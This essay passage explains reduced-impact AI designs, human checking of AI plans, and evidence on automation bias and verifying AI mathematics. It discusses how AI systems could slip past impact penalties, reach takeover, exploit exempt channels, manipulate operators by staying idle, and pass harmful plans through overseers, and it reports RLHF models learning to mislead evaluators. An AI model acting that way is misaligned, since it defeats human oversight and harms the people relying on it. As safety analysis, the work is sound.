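But people notice useful work and react to it. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the mere fact that an AI had done something might affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI development. If the doctors publish the cure and other hospitals rush to build similar systems, the treatment's impact might be 40 instead of 3. The system would then choose the treatment only if μ is between 0.01 and 0.0225. If the treatment's impact is above 45, the system never chooses it and switches directly from doing nothing to the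 takeover when μ falls below 0.02.

| μ | Best option if the treatment's impact is 3 | If it is 40 | If it is 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.1 | Treatment | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.015 | Treatment | Treatment | Takeover |
| 0.005 | Treatment | Takeover | Takeover |
| 0.001 | Takeover | Takeover | Takeover |

The operator doesn't have this table. An idle system looks the same at μ = 1 as at μ = 0.03, so its behaviour gives no warning that it is close to acting. With an impact of 40, an operator who lowered μ from 0.04 to 0.008 would skip the treatment entirely. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a million small reductions that produce no action, followed by one that takes the system straight into dangerous behaviour. Armstrong's post *Reduced impact AI* (2013) describes the same problem. For most weights the system either pursues its goal as if there were no penalty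 or does nothing, and he couldn't say what would happen in between.

Lowering μ in smaller steps helps if a safe range exists. When the treatment's impact is 40, an operator who never divides μ by more than 2.25 at a time can't skip the range. But calculating that figure requires the task score and impact of every option, including those nobody at the hospital has thought of. The operator could ask the system to list its options and their scores, but would then have to judge a report, like the user of a tool AI.

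The operator may also fail to notice that the system has left the safe range. Naiff and Goel observe that an action may have long-term effects that the system predicts but people don't. They add that the range may be unstable, so a value of μ that works today may not work later.

Arbital's *Low impact*, a page by Yudkowsky on a website that explained ideas in AI safety, describes how a setting of μ could stop working as a system becomes more intelligent. The system might realise that every option, including doing nothing, slightly affects every particle within reach. If a badly designed measure gave all three of the hospital's options an impact of 50, the penalty would no longer affect the choice, and the system would choose the takeover at every value of μ.

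The system might also consider very unlikely disasters. If a treatment had a one in a million chance of causing an impact of a billion, that chance would add 1,000 to its expected impact. The system might then spend all its effort reducing tiny risks. Yudkowsky therefore wants the penalty for a disaster to grow no faster than its probability shrinks. He recalls his alarm at seeing a penalty formula on a whiteboard with a denominator that could get very close to zero.

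In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong saw some protection in the fact that a system will calculate a higher *R*, and so be more likely to do nothing, if it predicts more consequences than its designers expected. However, operators are tempted to lower μ when a system is idle, and he worried that an AI might stay idle to get them to do so. Idleness is also expensive, and *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* suggests that competition encourages developers to cut corners on safety measures that add costs, including the training time needed to start cautiously and relax the limits slowly.

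### Exempting the message

Designers could leave μ high and exempt the effects they want, but those effects are hard to specify. Yudkowsky considers an AI that has to paint every car pink. People should be free to notice the new colour, so the designers might exempt everything that follows from completing the task. That would also exempt paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves after covering the cars.

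He then considers exempting only the consequences that most ways of doing the task have in common. This would exempt people noticing pink paint, which happens with almost any pink paint, but not the paint reproducing, which very little paint does. But if most ways of shutting down a nuclear power plant would release radioactivity, the release would be exempt too, even though people who ask an AI to shut down the plant want it to prevent one. He suspects that it may be impossible to separate allowed from forbidden consequences without saying which ones are good.

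Armstrong and Levinstein's "unsafe output channel" exempts only a message, *O*. Using their list of coarse variables, *V*, the penalty becomes

R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

As before, *X* means that the AI came on and *¬X* that it didn't. Both sides now assume the same message, so the comparison is between a world in which the AI came on and produced the message and one in which it stayed off but the message came out anyway.

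To make that second world possible, the designers connect the output wire to a noisy gas that types random characters if the AI stays off. The gas would type a particular string of 12 digits about once in a trillion attempts. This tiny chance doesn't affect the penalty, which compares only worlds where the message has appeared. But the designers must specify that the gas typed it because, as Daniel Dewey pointed out to Armstrong, if a sensible message comes from a machine that should be off, it's more likely that something else, such as a cosmic ray, switched the machine on.

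Suppose the AI sends the hospital the formula for a drug and also breaks into a supplier's computers. The break-in counts as impact, because a gas that typed the same formula would not have broken into anything. Now suppose the AI only sends the formula, but the drug is a slow poison. If the doctors trust the formula, they will give the drug to patients whether the AI or the gas typed it. The two worlds therefore match, and the AI incurs no penalty for the deaths.

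Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the message "can still be very dangerous", so reading it is no safer than reading an oracle's answer. Armstrong conceded that he had mainly built an AI with "no back channels for action", not really a reduced-impact one.

The operators can reduce the danger by restricting the message, for example to a pair of coordinates. They must also make sure that they learn nothing useful by any other route, so they can't watch the AI at work and have to judge its answer without seeing how the AI produced it. Armstrong notes that they could add a camera feed to the exempt channel if filming the AI were safe, but he says it isn't.

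A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* thought that choosing the range of permitted messages might be as hard as building an AI. If the range is too narrow, the answer is useless, and if it is too wide, the system can pursue its goal through the message. Some requests, such as asking how to build a laser on the Moon within a year, may have no safe range. Armstrong agreed that defining the channel might be the key to the whole problem. He had also suggested a smaller penalty on the message instead of none, but somebody would then have to set a second weight.

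### Waiting for an announcement of success

Armstrong and Levinstein's next method replaces the exempt message with an announcement that people make afterwards. If the AI stays off, something else in the box, such as a person, a chatbot or a random selector, sends advice, so a sensible message no longer shows that the AI is on. This alone would give the AI an incentive to imitate the chatbot perfectly. The operators therefore also agree to announce later whether the advice worked, and the penalty compares only worlds in which they announce success.

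In one version, the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random selector picks one if the AI is off. The operators announce success if the chosen stock outperforms all the others. Without the AI, the chance of success is 1 in 1,000.

If a randomly picked stock happened to win, the world would look quite ordinary, and an AI that picks a winner has to leave the world looking much the same. If it made its stock win by sabotaging the other 999 companies, the world would look very different and the penalty would be large. A recommendation that persuaded its readers to release the AI would also count as impact, because the message is no longer exempt from the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes a result that could have happened anyway much more likely.

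People have to define success, provide the alternative adviser and make the announcement honestly. They must not tell the AI to cause the announcement, because it could do so by deceiving or threatening whoever makes it. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the announcement a safe sign of success only because the comparison world contains no AI that could corrupt the announcement.

The alternative adviser must also have a reasonable chance of succeeding. A random selector might well pick the best compound from a hospital's list of 1,000, but it would almost never find a molecule that nobody has thought of. A world in which it did would be very strange, so a penalty that keeps the real world close to that one doesn't offer much protection.

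Repeated use causes the same problem. The chance of ten random picks in a row each beating 999 rivals is one in 10³⁰. After ten successes, people would realize that the adviser wasn't just lucky, and they would react to that discovery. The method therefore seems best suited to an occasional choice from a list, which is also what a low-bandwidth oracle does.

### Two systems and a laser

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a way to get a large effect without exempting anything. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people have a laser that could deflect it but don't know where to aim. A single low-impact AI would not help, because saving the planet is an enormous change. So they ask one AI, Alice, for the laser's x-coordinate and another, Bob, for its y-coordinate.

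The designers build Alice to care only about worlds in which Bob is off, however unlikely those are. Nobody has the y-coordinate in those worlds, so the laser will miss whatever Alice answers. Giving the correct x-coordinate therefore has almost no impact there, and she gives it. Bob is designed the same way and gives the y-coordinate. People combine the two coordinates and fire the laser.

A reader of Armstrong's *High impact from low impact* (2015), where the idea first appeared, asked why the operators don't just ask each AI for one coordinate without mentioning the other. The reader also noted that each AI would see some chance of people getting the missing coordinate elsewhere, which would make its own answer matter. Armstrong replied that "deflect the meteor but without having undue impact on the world" is hard to define, while a general notion of reduced impact and a false belief are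 easier to build in.

The operators have to divide the job into parts that are useless on their own. Coordinates are easy to divide, and even a yes-or-no question can be split. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a compound is toxic. It picks an unrelated yes-or-no puzzle that is too hard for its staff and equally likely to have either answer. One AI solves the puzzle, and the other says only whether the two questions have the same answer. Neither reply alone reveals anything about the compound, but together they show whether it is toxic. A course of treatment is much harder to split, because doctors adjust each step based on how the patient responded to the last one.

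The arrangement also fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other. Each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it move, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined. Even if they can't see each other, Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if he is on. In *High impact from low impact continued*, Armstrong calls this the arrangement's "critical flaw". Alice's objective covers only worlds where Bob is off, so it doesn't rule out a robot that starts a war when he is on.

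He suggests requiring that even a superintelligent reader of Alice's output could not work out that Bob's state mattered. He hopes that a robot built without any reference to Bob will behave equally safely whether Bob is on or off. In a later attempt, *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, the two AIs design the motivation of a robot that can move and see. The laser in that version makes a collision only about ten times less likely, so the AIs have to allow a smaller effect.

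Another commenter on the original post noticed that because Alice expects the asteroid to hit, she has little reason to avoid harm that the collision would wipe out. She might run a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money, to buy more computing hardware. If she chose investors who would not otherwise have withdrawn or spent their savings before the collision, the scheme would have little impact in the world she cares about. In the real world, the laser works and the investors lose their money. This objection seems especially serious because it follows from the same false assumption that leads Alice to help.

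Even a correct coordinate may not be safe. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), warned that an AI that works out the physics for itself might find an unintended way for the number to affect the world. She suggested that if people can write down a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can give the problem to an oracle that only does mathematics, and would then not need Alice and Bob.

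### Checking the plan before the system acts

In Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky gives people a more direct role. A task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence) follows a series of limited human orders, much like Bostrom's genie, and can ask its users questions before and during a task. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* adds that the AGI should ask before it develops any new technology or takes control of any new resources.

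The system can use the impact measure to choose what to ask its operators about, by sorting a plan's effects by size and showing them all the large ones. For a gene therapy, it might report to a hospital's ethics committee that the plan will permanently alter the patient's bone marrow, use three months' supply of a scarce drug and delay two other operations. The committee can accept the first effect and refuse the third, whereas a general penalty would count both as impact. This seems better than using the measure only as a penalty, because people no longer have to express their judgement as a single value of μ.

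The committee still depends on the measure to catch every effect its members would consider large, since they won't hear about the others. In *Safe plan identification and verification* (2016), Yudkowsky requires that the system find an acceptable plan and that the user be able to confirm through further questions that it is acceptable. A later section covers how well people do this checking. The system also has a reason to influence the people who check. Yudkowsky points out in *User manipulation* that a system that follows instructions will by default expect more success if its users give it easier ones.

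Yudkowsky calls a plan "abortable" if people can stop it midway and the part already done, together with the stopping procedure, has little impact. For example, a hospital that lets an AI replace its patient-record system could require the AI to keep the old system running until the new one has proved reliable. Switching off the AI would not be enough if it had already deleted half the records. An abort button protects patients only if somebody notices the problem while stopping still helps, and some treatments can't be made abortable at all.

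A critic in the comments on *Task-directed AGI* argued that involving people in every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical. To decide well, people might need advice from other AI systems, which would in turn need human decisions. If each decision raises three more, a single request leads to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 further decisions within four rounds.

The critic proposed that the system predict what its users would say and consult them only occasionally. A wrong prediction would usually cause an ordinary mistake, because even a crude model of people would predict that they wouldn't order their own deaths. The defender of checking replied that a system searching for plans that people would approve might find a fatal one that they would approve by mistake. The system's prediction would then be correct, and asking the users directly wouldn't prevent their deaths, because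 they would say yes.

The defender favoured checking because a system that avoids unnecessary effects and reports the large ones needs much less information about human values than one that decides for itself what counts as harm. The defender thought a system acting on its own long-term judgement would probably be much harder to build. The critic doubted that a system could avoid harm without predicting what its users would regard as harm. Neither had evidence that would settle this, but the objection that there would be too many decisions to check is strong for any system that works faster than a committee can meet to review them.

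### When small effects add up

Someone who checks one plan at a time can also miss effects that build up across many systems. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI that prescribes slightly more of an antibiotic that doctors normally keep in reserve, and each AI raises the country's rate of resistant infections by 0.01 per cent. Each hospital's ethics committee could reasonably approve such a small effect, but if the effects simply add up, the rate will rise by 10 per cent.

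A system may even calculate that it has almost no effect when its effect is large. *Low impact* describes this problem, which Armstrong noticed first, in two AIs that share a task and take over from each other if one stops. Each estimates its own impact at close to zero, because if it did nothing, the other would do nearly the same work. They do this however much they change together. A single AI could create the same problem by building its own backup during an earlier task.

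Designers could penalise the AI for the backup's effect on later tasks, but Arbital warns that an AI that minimises its impact across tasks may try to influence its programmers to give it lower-impact tasks.

Armstrong and Levinstein's patch, which makes each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, solves the backup problem. If each AI assumes that its partner is off, doing nothing would leave the work undone, so its own work counts in full. But the patch doesn't help with the antibiotics, because each hospital's AI would still find an effect of 0.01 per cent. The same kind of indifference also allows Alice and Bob to deflect an asteroid while each expects to change almost nothing.

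Someone outside the hospitals therefore has to track the total. A health authority that would accept a 1 per cent rise in resistant infections could limit each of the 1,000 systems to 0.001 per cent, a tenth of its present effect. To set that limit, the authority would have to know how many systems were running and have thought to count resistant infections.

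## How well people check the outputs of AI systems

An ethics committee that approves plans one at a time has to recognise the harmful ones. Suppose a hospital's planning system has 1,000 candidate plans, 50 of them harmful, and the committee would catch 90 per cent of the harmful plans and approve all the good ones. Five harmful plans would then look acceptable to the committee, along with the 950 good ones.

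### What selection does to a filter

If the system picks at random from the 955 plans that would pass, the chance of a harmful proposal is 5/955, or about 0.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent without the overseer. But a planner does not pick at random. If it proposes the highest-scoring plan that the overseer would accept, and the five harmful plans that the overseer misses score highest, the proposal is harmful every time, even though the overseer is just as accurate as before.

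Harmful plans may well score highest when the goal leaves something out. For example, there are more ways to raise the cure rate if a plan can ignore patients' consent. In other tasks, harmful plans may score no better than the rest. The table shows the cases between these two, according to how much more likely each hidden harmful plan is than each good plan to score highest.

| Likelihood of coming top, compared with a good plan | Chance that the proposal is harmful |
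|---|---|
| The same | 0.5% |
| 10 times | 5% |
| 100 times | 34% |
| 1,000 times | 84% |

At 10 times, the hospital runs the same risk as if it had no overseer and chose a plan at random.

This can happen even if the system does not predict the overseer's decisions. It could offer its plans in order of score, with the committee asking for another each time it rejects one. If the harmful plans come first, the committee must reject 50 in a row before it sees a good one. With a 90 per cent catch rate and independent mistakes, the chance of rejecting all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. A 99 per cent catch rate raises the chance to about 60 per cent. But a more thorough search can cancel out that improvement. If it turns up 500 harmful plans instead of 50, the chance falls back below 1 per cent.

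The hospital can also have the system choose less strictly by score. If the system draws at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans that pass, the five hidden harmful plans create a 5 per cent chance of harm instead of a certainty. The chosen plan will usually score a little lower.

Most experiments on human checking resemble the random draw, because the machine's errors have not been selected for being hard to notice. These experiments therefore measure how well people catch errors before such selection makes the task harder.

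### Combining people and machines

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI's help. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a human overseer would.

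Each difference here is a Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

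Two tasks from a single study show the pattern. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same in both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so anyone who overrules the AI either corrects a mistake or creates one. The drop from 73 to 69 per cent means that people created four more mistakes than they corrected for every 100 reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust their own judgement. If so, people overseeing a superhuman planner will, like the hotel-review readers, be bad at deciding when to overrule it.

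The same team has since built a continuously updated analysis that covers only generative AI. As of 26 October, it included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. The papers barely overlap with the earlier set, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, so the agreement between the two analyses is some added evidence for their findings. In both analyses, results vary greatly between experiments, and neither average is a good guide to what would happen in a particular hospital.

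The hospital may still have reason to keep its overseer despite these averages. They describe performance on a task that the experimenters chose and scored, whereas the overseer of a tool or an oracle is there partly in case the system is pursuing the wrong task. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) accept that keeping a person involved can be useful when an AI does not align with human values. An overseer who lowers average accuracy by four points would still be worth having if she stopped the one plan in a thousand that would kill patients, but average accuracy doesn't measure whether she would.

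### Automation bias in medicine

Some medical researchers test this more directly by giving doctors wrong advice on purpose. They study automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

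| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. An overseer who caught 45.5 per cent of the 50 harmful plans in the opening example would let through about 27 instead of five. The comparison is rough, because correct suggestions probably helped the readers and so widened the gap. The experimenters also simulated the AI and made it wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases. A real product would probably be wrong less often, which would give doctors fewer chances to learn to distrust it.

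Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated diagnosis experiment with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below its level without AI. The review also reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify.

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without a language model. Each had an hour for up to six written cases. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians who worked without it, so those who had access to it gained very little of the possible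 benefit. A hospital that responded to the mammogram results by telling doctors to be more sceptical could therefore lead them to disregard more good advice.

Later trials have been closer to ordinary practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of over-reliance in a randomised study where an AI made suggestions by voice while doctors were still questioning simulated patients. Timing may matter, because a suggestion that arrives before the doctor has formed an opinion can influence which questions she asks, and therefore what evidence she has for judging the suggestion.

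*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot called PreA with real patients and found no such sign. A classifier did little better than guessing at telling the notes of doctors in the chatbot groups from those of doctors without it. The researchers also found no significant difference in how doctors took histories, examined patients, made diagnoses, ordered tests or planned treatment. They took this as strong evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's text. But the results would look the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if it had mostly told them what they would have concluded anyway. The trial also does not show how doctors would have handled a wrong assessment from the chatbot.

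### Rewarding answers that look right

Training can select for wrong answers that look right, an effect that these medical experiments leave out. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward a model according to people's judgements of its answers. If people sometimes approve a wrong answer, the training also rewards whatever made that answer look right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined how well people check AI outputs on a question-answering task and a programming task. The researchers concluded that training with the usual, imperfect reward led models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong.

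The researchers also tried a perfect reward, given only when the model's answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, this training did not reward better explanations, and evaluators generally found the model's explanations unconvincing and chose the "unsure" label.

A developer who can see approval but not correctness may therefore choose the worse model. The figures below are invented to show how.

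| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 70% | 60% |
| Right answers that people approve | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong answers that people approve | 20% | 60% |
| All answers that people approve | 55% | 75% |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 11% | 32% |

People approve Model B's answers more often, although it is right less often and nearly a third of its approved answers are wrong. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model having any aim of deceiving people.

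The RLHF experiments are two years old, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current systems. Experts have since had similar difficulty checking much more advanced work. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all 10 problems in First Proof, a research-level mathematics challenge. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the First Proof team, gave part of the reason in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. He said that some of the AI's mistakes were ones that a person who understood the terminology would hardly make. Mathematicians normally treat command of the vocabulary as a sign that the writer understands the subject, but that sign is unreliable for AI systems. Abouzaid's remark doesn't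 show that RLHF caused the errors.

A system can make checking easier by declining to answer when it has no solution. One of OpenAI's models did this on the sixth question of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In an interview with Scientific American, Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI discussed why this was a major step towards stopping AI systems from making things up.

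### Proofs that a computer can check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 2,021 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 43 × 47 = 2,021. A check like this never passes a wrong answer, however persuasive the accompanying explanation is and however many wrong answers the machine tried first.

Mathematicians can get something similar for long proofs by writing them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, mostly produced by an unreleased model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it has supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs and will add more. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*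 (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI acknowledges some of the others could contain problems.

Some of the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released contained errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results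 that have no Lean proof.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, far more than the release includes. Suppose it solved 320 of the 4,000 and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 1 per cent of the other 3,680. A publisher who could not tell the wrong proofs from the correct ones would release 357 results, and about 10 per cent of them would be wrong. Requiring a complete Lean proof for each result would exclude the wrong ones.

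People still have to check that the theorem proved in Lean is the intended one. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For some results this should be quick. One paper takes 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is used to study how prime numbers are spaced. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard Lean library's definition of the function. To find out whether the theorem is true, a mathematician can read those nine lines carefully and let the computer check the rest, which is an easier task than most overseers can expect.

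However, a successful Lean check does not show that the proof in the written paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked the model to put this proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and wrote a valid proof. Lean accepted the new proof, although the one they had supplied was still wrong.

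They found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can break down in a finite time. At one point the written paper bounds a quantity using four additional derivatives, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere the two versions reach different bounds by different arguments.

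Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The researchers also argue that a faithful translation requires resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and that no computer program could resolve all of them. This limit applies to translation in general, and people can still compare a particular paper with its code.

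Even a correct theorem can be less important than its announcement suggests. In October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics. It initially gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists. After the committee released it, the blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* objected that reviews of the main result had mostly checked whether the Lean version agreed with the written claims. The blogger also rejects the promoters' suggestion that the result solves half of the prize problem associated with the theory. This is one critic's view, but Lean cannot settle the dispute, because it checks whether a conclusion follows, not whether the conclusion answers the question that physicists care about.

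### Forecasts and policy advice

No program checks a plan to close three district hospitals and spend the money on home care the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. A hospital can roughly rank its AI system's outputs by how much human judgment they need.

| Output | Available check | What people must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Factors of a number | Multiply them | Nothing |
| A proof in Lean | Run the checker | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
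| A new drug | Laboratory tests and trials | Whether it does harm that the tests do not look for |
| A forecast of influenza cases | Compare many forecasts with the results | Whether the record applies to an unusual year |
| A plan to reform the health service | Small trials of some parts | Most of the long-term effects, and whether they are worth having |

People can check forecasts against results, but a few results give little information about rare disasters. Suppose the system reports a 1 per cent risk of disaster for each of 20 separate plans, when the true risk is 5 per cent. There is still a 36 per cent chance that all 20 will go well. People would need to see 59 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 5 per cent.

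People may not know whether policy advice was good even after they have followed it. If waiting times fall after a health reform, they might have fallen without it. A foundation can fund one research project chosen by an oracle and another chosen at random and compare the results, as Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested, but a country has only one national health service. People also disagree about what a reform should achieve, so they may judge the same results differently.

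If people defer more when verification is difficult, they will tend to defer most to the outputs at the bottom of the table, where they have the least protection from a bad answer. The hospital can sometimes replace a question with one higher in the table. For example, it could ask for a prediction that a six-month trial in one district could test, instead of asking which reform is best. This would help with reforms that work gradually and locally, but it would reveal little about effects that appear only when the whole country changes at once.

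### Giving the checker an AI

Overseers can get help checking an AI system's output. A second AI system can write a critique that lists faults in the output. In a debate, two systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. People can also decompose a task into pieces small enough to check.

Bastounis and colleagues successfully used GPT-6 Astra as a critic in work on the Navier-Stokes proof. They told it they were concerned about one lemma and asked it to find any mismatch with the Lean code. After 3 minutes and 24 seconds, it reported the difference between four and five derivatives and identified the relevant lines. A model asked for faults may invent some, but the mathematicians could check this one in the file.

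A verdict without reasons is less useful. The mathematician who wrote ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the October release and got an answer that described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". A senior colleague of hers had read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Neither response establishes whether the mathematics is right, and a reader who can't follow the proof can't tell whether the model's dismissal is better founded than the proof.

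In the opening example, suppose a critic detects four of the five harmful plans that the overseer would miss, but also raises false alarms about 10 per cent of the 950 good ones. The overseer receives 99 warnings, only four of them correct. If she investigates them all and judges each correctly, one harmful plan remains, and the risk of drawing a harmful plan at random falls from 0.5 to about 0.1 per cent. But if the system proposes the highest-scoring plan that passes both checks, and the remaining harmful plan has the highest score, the proposal is still harmful every time. Critics therefore protect much better against chance errors than against a search that continues until a harmful plan passes the checks.

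The case for debate assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. If one system's answer is that a drug is safe, its opponent can point to a particular trial, and the dispute may narrow to a single number that the judge can look up. This works only if the judge recognises a good rebuttal. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the number of claims sways people more than their accuracy, so a debater might win by making more claims than its opponent can answer. The two systems may also share a mistake, which the debate would then not expose. A debate about a health reform may narrow to a prediction about the next 20 years, which the judge cannot look up.

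Some experimental evidence supports decomposition. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combined systems did better, relative both to people alone and to the better of people or AI alone, when people and AI handled different parts of the task. In 2024 the researchers had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and the average gain in those could have been due to chance. The newer evidence is still a correlation. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from others in their tasks or participants, and the researchers call for controlled tests.

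When reviewers divide the work, someone must also check how the parts connect. The sign error in OpenAI's release spread from one manuscript to two others. Another manuscript in the release claims to settle whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the release, neither of which anyone had confirmed. A referee could find no mistake in those pages and still approve a false theorem, because one of the two results could be wrong.

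Explanations are the simplest help a system can give, but the evidence on them is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI that explained itself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. These findings can all be true, because an explanation that increases people's trust in a usually correct AI will raise their average performance but also make them more likely to accept its rare mistakes. Catching those mistakes matters more for a safety check than average performance does. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that research on language models in diagnosis has mostly measured whether the models' answers are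 correct and has neglected how their explanations influence doctors.

When an AI checks other work, someone also has to review its output. In *AutoAnalysis*, for example, AI agents found the papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers reviewed a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Even finding no errors in a sample of that size would have ruled out only error rates above about 10 per cent. They also had a second agent, built on a different family of models, review a random sample. The two agents largely agreed, but the researchers caution that different models may make similar errors.

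A hospital could test an AI critic by mixing plans known to be harmful into those the critic reviews. This would show how often the critic catches the kinds of harm that staff already know how to put into a plan.

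## Whether people keep the role the designs give them

A hospital still has to wait for its reviewers, even when they are good at spotting harmful plans. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the essayist Gwern argues that this delay will lead people to replace tools with agents. He also argues that systems that choose their own data and computations become more capable than those that don't.

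### The cost of waiting

The first argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. When one step of a process gets faster, the unchanged steps take up a larger share of the total time. For example, if an AI drafts a treatment plan and a doctor then spends 10 minutes deciding whether to approve it, those 10 minutes become a larger share of the total as the AI gets faster.

| AI's time | Doctor's time | Total | Gain in speed from removing the doctor |
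|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.2 times |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 11 times |

Because the doctor doesn't get faster, each improvement in the AI makes it more tempting to remove her. Gwern thinks people may eventually replace the human even with an AI that is worse in many other respects, if it is much faster or cheaper. His example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of decisions. Firms therefore keep few people in the loop, and when a program goes wrong, those people may struggle to find the fault before losses mount.

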